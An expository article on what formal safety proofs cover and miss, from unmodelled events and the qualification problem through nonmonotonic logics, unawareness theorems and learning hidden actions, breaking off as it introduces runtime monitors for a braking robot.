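# Unknown unknowns, open worlds and events outside the model in verified systems

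## What a safety proof covers and what can fall outside it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program, or a machine it controls, behaves as its designers require. Engineers use it in railway signalling, aircraft software, operating-system kernels and cryptography, where failures can be costly or deadly. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers all the runs, possibly infinitely many, that a mathematical description of the system allows. But the proof applies only to that description. If the real machine or its surroundings do something the description leaves out, people can get hurt even though the theorem is still true.

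Verifying a system involves four things. The controller reads sensors and decides what to do. The world model describes mathematically what the controller acts on and how that responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes requiring safety guarantees of this kind for AI systems, uses the same term. The assumptions are conditions on the environment or the hardware that the proof takes for granted. The property is the claim to be proved, which in safety work usually has the form "this bad state never occurs".

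A small example has all four. Water runs through a valve into a tank 200 cm deep. A controller reads the water level once a second, then shuts the valve if the level is above 198 cm and opens it otherwise. In the world model, the level rises at a steady rate r while the valve is open and stays constant while it is shut. The assumptions are that the level starts at or below 200 cm and that r is at most 2 cm per second. The property is that the tank never overflows. The proof starts from any reading at which the level is at or below 200 cm. If the level is above 198 cm, the valve shuts and the level stays where it is. If it is 198 cm or less, the valve is open for a second, which adds at most 2 cm. Either way, the level stays at or below 200 cm up to and including the next reading. Since it also starts at or below 200 cm, the tank never overflows for as long as the loop runs.

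### Reading the theorem

Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, gives theorems of this kind the form

A → [(ctrl; plant)∗] S

Here A stands for the assumptions, ctrl for one decision of the controller, plant for the stretch of physical behaviour that follows it, and S for the safety property. The semicolon means "and then", the star means "any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that if A holds at the start, S holds afterwards, however many times the controller decides and the world responds. When A is false, the formula is true whatever the tank does, so it gives no information about that case.

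Platzer describes how each symbol can be a source of problems. S may not express the safety property the engineer needs. A may set conditions so strict that nobody could ever switch the system on. The term ctrl is a model of the controller, and the code in the machine may differ from it. The term plant is a model of physics, which has no source code to check the model against.

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) traces an airline incident to faulty requirements. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between the tanks, and the one ranked healthier drove the outputs. Both had known faults. The one ranked healthier could not put its commands on the data bus, so the pumps never received its correct commands. The backup stayed off because the two computers had not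 both failed. Since the fault lay in the requirements, checking the software against its low-level requirements would have found nothing wrong.

Applying a theorem about a model to a real machine requires further assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call a proved property of the model an abstract guarantee, and the matching claim about the deployed machine in its surroundings an operational guarantee. They define an assumption as a condition that must hold for the abstract guarantee to carry over. This is broader than Platzer's A. In the tank example, A bounds the inflow inside the model, but Li and colleagues would also count the claim that the water in the real tank follows the model's equation. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Assumptions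 about the model were the most common. Those about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and those about neural networks were rarely explicit. An engineer who wants to know what would void a published guarantee may therefore have to work it out alone. This matters if, as Rushby expects, violated assumptions will be the main source of failure in certified software.

### Departures from the model

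The mildest departure from a world model occurs when a modelled quantity leaves its assumed range. If somebody fits a larger pump to the tank and r becomes 3 cm per second, the model still includes r, but its bound is wrong. Rushby gives a real case, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplied the aircraft's motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart algorithm assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

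Sometimes a model omits a kind of event that its designers know well. For example, a model of an open tank may leave out the rain that falls in while the valve is shut, though one more term in the equation would have covered it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a real case, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

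An ontological gap exists when something occurs for which the model has no variable, category or event type. Suppose the tank's last load left a residue that foams on contact with water. The model's only physical quantities are a water level and a rate of rise, and no value of either describes foam pouring over the rim. Lord Kelvin's model had such a gap when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat. He left out heating by radioactive decay because nobody knew about it yet. Ord and colleagues observe that the same omission today would count as an ordinary modelling mistake. Whether an omission is a forgotten event or an ontological gap therefore depends on what people know, which can change after the proof is finished.

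Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002. In a verified system, a known unknown is something that the designers listed as uncertain, and an unknown unknown is something that matters to safety but that they neither modelled nor listed. This distinction does not closely match the one between ontological gaps and everything else. Everybody knows that it rains, but rain is a known unknown only if the designers remembered it, for example by writing "tank must be covered" in the manual. If they forgot it, it is an unknown unknown. An ontological gap can also be a known unknown. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents proofs that encryption code computes the correct results. The proofs do not address side channels, the leaks through which an attacker learns a secret from,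 say, the time a computation takes, but the developers list this omission among their trust assumptions.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* defines a black swan as an event outside regular expectations that has an extreme impact and that people afterwards explain as if they could have predicted it. The model's vocabulary doesn't determine whether the last two conditions, which concern consequences and hindsight, are met. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, but his ignorance of it hurt nobody, so it was not a black swan. Taleb also makes the term relative to an observer, since the day of slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. For a verified system, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the designers' model could have represented the event and, if so, why it did not.

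### What a proved bound is worth

Many safety proofs yield a probability: harm occurs less than once in so many hours. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is conditional. It is the probability of harm given that the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of harm itself, divide all the ways in which harm can happen into those where the model holds and those where it fails. The two groups do not overlap and leave nothing out, so their probabilities add up:

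P(harm) = P(harm and model holds) + P(harm and model fails)

By the definition of conditional probability, each term on the right is a product:

P(harm) = P(harm | model holds) × P(model holds) + P(harm | model fails) × P(model fails)

Suppose a system has a proved bound of 1 in a billion per hour on the chance of harm while its model holds. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and that a failure leads to harm 1 time in 10. The hourly chance of harm with the model holding is at most 10⁻⁹ × 0.99999, or just under one in a billion. The hourly chance of harm with the model failing is 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the proved bound. If this system does harm somebody, the odds are at least about a thousand to one that the model had failed at the time.

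Even a proof that improved the bound from one in a billion to zero would therefore lower the total only from about 1.001 to 1.000 per million hours. To reduce the second term to the size of the first, engineers must make departures from the model a thousand times rarer, make each departure a thousand times less likely to end in harm, or combine smaller improvements in both.

The inputs here are invented, but an example from Ord and colleagues gives a similar result. They consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is again just over one in a million. Their condition is broader than "the model holds", since it requires an adequate background theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Whether an argument is sound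 also doesn't change over time, whereas the inflow to a tank can exceed its bound one day and return to normal the next. If a thousand machines share a model with a lasting flaw, they are all at risk together, which an hourly average doesn't show.

Two examples suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not too pessimistic for a careful argument. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal got the scrutiny of the top tier. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to bound the risk of its producing a dangerous form of matter at 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far higher than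 the bound. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, which anyone alive to make the argument would necessarily observe. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so this flaw had not hidden any danger.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling probability estimate, but when the proved figure is one in a billion, there is hardly any room below it, and practically any value of P(harm | model fails) raises the total. The second term never reaches zero, since any new argument may be flawed too. Ord and colleagues accept this, but argue that a second, independent argument shrinks the term because both would have to fail at once. They also admit that nobody knows P(harm | model fails) with any precision, which is the more serious problem. Although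 the equation is an identity and cannot be wrong, its results are only as accurate as the guesses used as inputs.

### Bugs in verified software

Software is a good test case because investigators can trace which part of the argument failed. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, ran the systems under a tool that duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes, checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others, and reported their findings to the developers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications,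 and three were in the verification tools. One tool bug could cause the build program to pass any code, including code that asserted a falsehood. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the protocols, the intricate part that the proofs did cover. A one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs, but they warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are larger and in real use. The IronFleet developers disputed one specification bug because they understood the property differently.

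All three kinds of departure appear among the 16. Verdi's receiving buffer was too small for the packet that a server needed after falling behind, so a quantity was out of range. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, an internet protocol that is well known to lose or duplicate packets, and a duplicate could overwrite a new value with an old one. The closest to an ontological gap was in code generated from Verdi's verified part. When a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function exhausted the stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls, and the leading server crashed. The proof did not cover stack memory at all. These findings show where gaps lie in three research prototypes, but they don't include a failure rate per hour, so they cannot supply the 1 in 100,000 figure in the worked example.

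Findings from 2026 mostly follow the same pattern, with some exceptions closer to the core. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set an AI agent to attack a compression library that has proofs in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found a crash in an unverified file parser and a memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, on which every compiled Lean program depends.

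Cryptographic libraries have a more contested record. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries, one of them libcrux. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. In February, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written for Cryspen, the company that maintains libcrux, had said that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. It also acknowledged that Bhargavan's colleagues had twice found errors in the specifications they were using to verify an older library, HACL\*. Kobeissi's count of four comes from a later revision of a preprint, and Bhargavan has a commercial interest in libcrux, but both accounts place most of the problems outside the proofs and some of them in the specifications.

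Even the program that checks the proofs can have bugs. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug in its kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects proofs. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. A separate checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, which is the benefit Ord and colleagues expect from a second argument. But the researcher who discovered the kernel bug showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, so a second checker may not protect against an attacker even if the two checkers' accidental failures are independent.

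More checkers and repairs can reduce that risk. They help less with the specification, because somebody has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people need. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents build verified checkers. Its reviewers found defects in specifications, including some in the published standards. The paper lists specifications as the project's remaining risk and acknowledges that no proof can show they are adequate.

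## The river-crossing puzzle: why preconditions cannot all be listed

Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river, where they find a rowboat with two seats. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. How can all six get across? John McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, was less interested in the answer than in the earlier step of turning the English text into a world model.

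The model he discusses, which he takes from Saul Amarel, describes each situation by three digits: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings:

331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000

First a missionary and a cannibal row over, then the missionary rows back, and so on. We can check the plan by confirming that, in each of the twelve states, cannibals do not outnumber missionaries on any bank that has missionaries. This is a small safety proof, and like the proof about the water tank, it covers only the states and moves in its model. The only events in that model are crossings by one or two missionaries, one or two cannibals, or one of each.

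McCarthy then imagines giving the puzzle to somebody who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. The text mentions no bridge, but it does not rule one out. If McCarthy rules out bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When McCarthy shows him the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. If McCarthy fixes that, he says a sea monster might swallow the boat. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce. None of his suggestions contradicts the text, even after translation into formal logic, so nobody can refute him by deduction from the text alone.

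A rowboat will carry people across a river only if it has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. The hull must also be sound, the rower awake, and the river not frozen. Somebody can always add to this list. McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" to mean that nobody can list all the conditions under which an action has its intended effect. The frame problem, by contrast, concerns how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, such as the colour of the boat. The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects, such as moving a sandwich under the seat across the river too.

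One could add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy considers this cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it. Engineers are free to make that assumption, and a safety proof may well include it, but somebody later has to inspect the real boat, and the assumption provides no list of things to check.

### Treating the list as complete

Logicians have proposed several rules for filling such gaps in a description. The simplest comes from databases. If an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a clerk will conclude that it does not. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this rule the closed-world assumption and defined it formally. Let DB be the set of statements in the database, and write DB ⊢ P(t) if P(t), the statement that the objects t have the property P, follows from them. For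 every such statement that does not follow, the rule adds its negation:

closed(DB) = DB ∪ {¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t)}

Under the open-world assumption, whatever does not follow from the database stays unknown. In Reiter's example there are four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database records that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask which teachers do not teach B, we get no names, because a missing record does not prove that a teacher doesn't teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d.

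Reiter points out that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain, and thinks that most applications meet this condition. Flight schedules meet it because the airline decides which flights exist, whereas no one decides how many ways a boat can fail.

The rule also breaks down on partial knowledge. Suppose a boatman reports that either the hull leaks or an oar has a crack, but he can't tell which. The database then contains one statement:

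Leak ∨ Crack

Suppose the database says that the hull leaks or an oar has a crack. Neither fault follows from this on its own, so the rule adds both ¬Leak and ¬Crack. The three statements contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a program could now prove that the boat is safe. Reiter shows that this cannot happen if the original database is consistent and contains only Horn clauses, which are statements that, when written as a series of alternatives, have at most one alternative without a "not". "Every flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves a meal" is a Horn clause, but fault reports often have the form "the hull leaks or an oar has a crack", which is not.

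### Circumscription: as little abnormality as possible

McCarthy's own remedy, circumscription, compares whole descriptions of the world and keeps those in which as little as possible is abnormal. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, bases most of his examples on minimising abnormality in this way. Writing Ab(x) for "x is abnormal", the rowboat b needs two facts:

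Boat(b)

Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Crosses(x)

The second fact means that any boat with nothing wrong with it gets its passengers across. Given both facts, the boat may be normal and cross, abnormal and cross anyway, or abnormal and fail to cross. In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in all three cases, so Crosses(b) does not follow.

Circumscription discards any situation that has a rival with strictly fewer abnormal things, in the sense that the rival's abnormal things are some but not all of the original's. The situation with a normal boat beats the other two. It is the only one left, and in it the boat crosses. If A(Ab, Crosses) stands for the two facts, the circumscribed theory is

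A(Ab, Crosses) ∧ ¬∃p,q [A(p, q) ∧ p < Ab]

which means that the facts hold and that no other choice of properties p and q would satisfy them with fewer abnormal things. The q is necessary because it allows Crosses to change during the comparison. Without it, the boat that is abnormal and fails to cross would survive. Its only rival would be a normal boat that fails to cross, which violates the second fact.

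Now add that the boat leaks, and that leaky boats are abnormal:

Leaks(b)

Leaks(x) → Ab(x)

The boat is abnormal in every remaining situation. It crosses in some of them and not in others, and all are equally abnormal, so we can no longer conclude that the boat crosses, nor can we conclude that it doesn't. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, because, as McCarthy explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a proof from some set of premises is also a proof from any set that contains those premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity and describe circumscription, which lacks it, as nonmonotonic.

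A safety proof is also monotonic, so the theorem "if the boat is normal, it crosses" still holds after someone finds a leak. The leak shows that the boat is not normal. Circumscription gives a rule for when to assume that the boat is normal and when to stop assuming it.

The withdrawal above took two new facts, that the boat leaks and that leaks are abnormal. If somebody records only the leak, the program goes on treating the boat as normal. If somebody sees the boat fail to cross, Ab(b) follows from the original rule without any named cause, though for a sinking boat this inference comes too late to keep the passengers out of the water. Being able to infer a problem without naming it is an advantage of having a general predicate for "something wrong with the boat". McCarthy expects some philosophers to dislike such entities, and challenges them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something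 else wrong with the boat" without them.

Circumscription also handles the boatman's report better. Minimising leaks and cracks leaves two possible situations, one with only a leak and one with only a crack. This avoids a contradiction, but the program will conclude that the boat has just one of the two faults, although the report allows for both.

### Defaults, and a gun that unloads itself

Reiter developed another approach, default logic, in which the jump to a conclusion is a rule of inference. A default rule has three parts, usually written α : M β / γ. Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, read it as "if you believe α, and it is consistent to believe β, then believe γ". For the rowboat, the rule could be

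Boat(x) : M Crosses(x) / Crosses(x)

so that one believes a boat will cross unless something known contradicts it. Applying the default rules as far as they will go produces an extension, a consistent set of beliefs, and sometimes there is more than one. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans by default are not, one extension makes Nixon a pacifist and the other does not. Hanks and McDermott count something as a conclusion only if it belongs to every extension, so here nothing follows about Nixon's pacifism.

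Reiter's later precondition axioms for robot programs are blunter. The programmer lists the important conditions for an action and declares that together they are sufficient:

Possible(row) ↔ HasOars ∧ ¬Leaks

This makes reasoning fast, and engineers do something similar when they state the assumptions of a safety proof. But the double arrow rules out any precondition not on the list, so if the river freezes, the axiom still implies that rowing is possible.

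In 1982 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, argued in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that logic, including nonmonotonic logic, was unsuitable for common-sense knowledge. *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) takes up his example, the rule that a bird can fly unless something prevents it, which has the same form as the rule for the rowboat. A few years later, Hanks and McDermott found an even simpler story on which nonmonotonic logics failed.

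In their story, now known as the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Call the situations before and after these events S0, S1, S2 and S3. To avoid listing everything that each event leaves alone, Hanks and McDermott use McCarthy's rule that facts normally persist:

True(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → True(f, result(e, s))

A fact f that is true in situation s stays true after event e, unless f is abnormal with respect to e in s. Two more axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting somebody with a loaded gun kills him, so "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.

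In the intended outcome, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the person. The only abnormality is Ab(alive, shoot, S2). The axioms also allow an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, although they include no cause for this. The shot then does nothing, the person lives, and the only abnormality is Ab(loaded, wait, S1). Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription keeps both outcomes. The person dies in only one of them, so the death does not follow.

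Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and concluded that all three formalisms were inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning. That conclusion was too strong, because Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* soon presented a generalised form of circumscription that captures their procedure for reaching the intended outcome, which is to work forward in time, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens unless the facts require it. Since the wait comes before the shot, the gun stays loaded. But preferring late surprises can also give wrong answers. If you park a car on Monday and it is gone on Wednesday, the same procedure puts the theft at the last possible moment. Later researchers devised other formalisms that avoid the Yale problem. Minimisation is still a problem for safety because it compares sets of surprises without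 any information about which surprises are likely. A programmer has to supply that information separately for each kind of story.

### A conjecture about the boat is not an inspection

With suitable axioms, a program that uses these methods can reach the conclusions a sensible person would, and give them up when it learns of a relevant problem. McCarthy writes that circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because puzzles have a convention that nothing unmentioned matters. But somebody who met these six people at a real river would treat the result as a hypothesis. A program could act on its plan immediately, or first look for facts that might change it.

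Suppose a program has identical records for two rowboats, but one has a rotten plank that nobody has noticed. Circumscription yields the same conclusion for both boats because the conclusion depends only on the records, so it provides no evidence that either boat is sound. In the previous section's equation, assuming that nothing is abnormal does not change P(model fails). Lowering that probability requires an inspection or a change to the world, such as the platform doors that keep people off the tracks of Paris Metro line 14.

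McCarthy doubted that probabilities could cover the preconditions left off the list. He did not think anyone could take seriously the probability of a bridge, given three missionaries and three cannibals with these eating habits. He also observed that people picture the normal case before they think of sea monsters, let alone of how likely they are. This is a good objection to assigning a probability to every unlisted event, but it is less convincing against a single probability for all of them together. "Something is wrong with the boat" is one event, however many causes it may have, and a ferry company that logs its failed crossings can estimate how often it happens without listing the causes. The estimate will be little help with failures too rare to have appeared in the log.

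Open-universe probabilistic models are partly open to the unknown, because they assign probabilities to how many objects exist as well as to their properties. A program that tracks boats by radar can infer from a stray echo that there is probably a boat it had no record of. But the modeller has to declare the types of object in advance. If the types are boats and buoys, the program has to attribute an echo from the sea monster to a boat, a buoy or noise.

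### Why an ordinary model has no room for unawareness

All these methods need a vocabulary in which somebody can state the problem, even if only as "something wrong with the boat". An ontological gap, where that vocabulary is missing, is harder to handle. Economists met this problem when modelling people who sign contracts without foreseeing what might happen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid his planned driveway. He does not know about the regulations or realize that he does not know.

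The standard way to model knowledge starts from a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. An agent knows an event if it is true in every state she considers possible. Such models seem at first able to represent the man with the driveway. In a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story that Dekel and colleagues use, a dog barks if a human breaks in and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. The possible states are a (a human intruder), b (a dog intruder) and c (no intruder). If Watson hears barking or howling, he knows who is there. If he hears nothing, he doesn't realize that the silence means there is no intruder, and still considers all three states possible.

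In state c, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge. If he knew that he lacked it, he could rule out state a, where he would hear the barking and know about the intruder. This looks like unawareness of a human intruder, and it occurs only in state c. The events "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody has broken in" are therefore the same set of states. Watson is aware of the second event, since in every state he knows that he does not know that it has occurred. The model thus makes him aware of the fact that he is unaware of a human intruder, which Dekel and colleagues consider completely unreasonable.

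They then prove that the difficulty is general. Write K(E) for the set of states in which the agent knows event E, U(E) for the set in which she is unaware of it, and ¬E for all states outside E. They impose three axioms on unawareness:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of this particular event.
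- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models of knowledge also satisfy necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that she always knows whatever is true in every state. In the compact form that Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives, the proof has four steps:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection

U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility applied to the event U(E)

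¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), because K(U(E)) is empty by KU introspection, so its complement is Ω

¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation

So U(E) is empty for every E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

Under KU introspection, an agent can know that there is something she has not thought of, but she cannot know what it is. The designers of a verified system can therefore suspect that their model has gaps without violating any of the axioms.

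Dekel and colleagues trace the result to the fact that states in such a model are both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of something, her descriptions should leave it out, but the analyst's should include it. In the tank example, the model represents the controller's uncertainty about whether its valve has jammed as two possible states. An engineer who thought of foam could add a third state for it, but foam would then be one more thing that the controller can be uncertain about.

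### Replies to the theorem

Necessitation is the obvious axiom to attack. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that an agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use the axiom to refute the standard model. He replaces it with a version that allows for unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had anticipated part of this with an example of a standard model without necessitation in which the agent really is unaware of something, but they object to it on other grounds. They propose a weaker axiom, that an agent who is aware of a statement knows the obvious truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself. Together with the other three axioms, this implies that an agent who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Anyone who wants to keep the standard model and those three axioms therefore has to give up the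 weaker axiom too, which is much harder to argue against.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) goes further and denies that the theorem establishes its claimed conclusion. It separates three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may be inadequate for one, but that there is no reason to think they cannot represent the other two. The theorem's reach may therefore depend on the meaning of "unaware". Dekel and colleagues mean failing to foresee a possibility, as a doctor fifty years earlier failed to foresee AIDS. This is also the meaning that matters for unknown unknowns in a safety proof.

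Most of the replies that Schipper surveys accept the theorem and enrich the model. He illustrates them with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might cut the value by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures (1988) keep a single set of four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation, and give each person a list of the statements he or she can think about. A person explicitly knows a statement only if it is on that list and true in every state he or she considers possible. "There may be an innovation" is true in every state, but the owner does not explicitly know it, because his list has no statements about innovations.

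*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces instead of one. States in the richest space describe both the lawsuit and the innovation, while those in poorer spaces describe only one or neither. The owner reasons in the space that contains only the lawsuit. This separates the analyst's descriptions from the agent's, as Dekel and colleagues had suggested, and allows unawareness without contradiction.

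These awareness structures are useful to an outsider who already has the full picture. Schipper remarks that if somebody showed one to the buyer, she would become aware of the lawsuit. Safety engineers can likewise use such a model to describe a controller that lacks a concept they have themselves, but not to write down what they have missed.

### Searching for what one has not thought of

Even if nobody can write down the missing possibilities, a machine might discover them. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) examines when this is possible. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard model for planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The paper considers a decision maker who does not know all the actions but realises that there may be more. She has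 one extra action, "explore", which leaves her in the same state and sometimes reveals a new action.

The function D(j, t) gives the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds if j actions remain hidden and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability can rise with t, as when someone looking for the power button on a phone rules out one spot after another. It can also fall, as when someone looking for a mathematical proof has failed so often that she may begin to doubt there is one.

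With one action left to find, the probability that the first t attempts all fail is a product:

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

Halpern and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero, and the decision maker can learn to do nearly as well as someone who knew all the actions from the start. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the product stays above some positive number. In some such cases, no method of learning comes close to the best result, however long she keeps trying. The table shows the chance of still not having found the action under three discovery rates.

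| D(1, t) | Sum | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | finite | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

The last row is an example from the paper. The product simplifies to (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is always above one half. The decision maker knows that there is exactly one hidden action and knows its reward, but her chance of finding it always stays below one half.

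When the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm learns near-optimal behaviour. In each state, it explores until the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the chance of missing the action in a given state is then at most δ/(4N). With 10 states and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the sum must reach about 6.7. That takes 67 attempts per state at a constant rate of 0.1, and about 1,200 at a rate of 1/(t + 1). If N is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess and keeps raising it.

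A constant rate is realistic if the machine tests possible actions at random from a finite set that its designers understand. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, where the designers can divide the possible control inputs into finitely many combinations. In other cases the rate is harder to justify. The algorithm takes D as an input, which Halpern and colleagues interpret as the decision maker's subjective probability, and a decision maker who doesn't know what she is missing will have trouble estimating how quickly she would find it.

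They also describe a case in which a long search that finds nothing proves very little. Suppose D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), so that new actions are harder to find when more of them remain hidden. They acknowledge that this assumption is odd. The chance of finding nothing in t attempts is then j/(t + j), which is 90 per cent when there are nine times as many hidden actions as attempts. The decision maker can work out how long she needs to search only if she has an upper bound on the number of actions.

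Unknown states pose a further difficulty for safety. Halpern and colleagues write that unknown states, unlike unknown actions, cause no major problems, because a decision maker who lands in a new state can learn about it with standard techniques. This is reasonable when success means a high average reward over a long time, since a few bad steps hardly affect the average. But a rowing party that discovers the state "sinking" by entering it may not survive to use what it learns.

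## A robot with a proved controller that checks its own model

Designers cannot list every way the world may depart from their model, but they can add a runtime monitor, a component that checks many times a second whether the machine's latest measurements still fit the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from the safety proof.

As an example, take a robot that drives in a straight line towards an obstacle. Its speed is v metres per second, it is d metres from the obstacle, and it makes a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds. The robot is a hybrid system, which means that it combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its controller has two choices:

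- cruise at the present speed, but only if d ≥ 0.1v + v²/4
- brake, at any time

In the world model, v stays constant while the robot cruises. While it brakes, v falls at a rate b that is constant within each cycle and at least 2 m/s². The property is that d never drops below zero.

A robot braking at 2 m/s² from speed v travels v²/4 metres before it stops. The proof shows that the distance d to the obstacle is always at least that long, so v² ≤ 4d. Braking preserves this condition because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the obstacle. Cruising preserves it because the controller may cruise only if there is room for another 0.1 seconds at speed v and then a full stop. A condition that every cycle preserves is called an invariant. At 2 m/s, the robot may decide to cruise when it is as close as 1.2 m to the obstacle, so in the worst case it starts to brake 1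 m away.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

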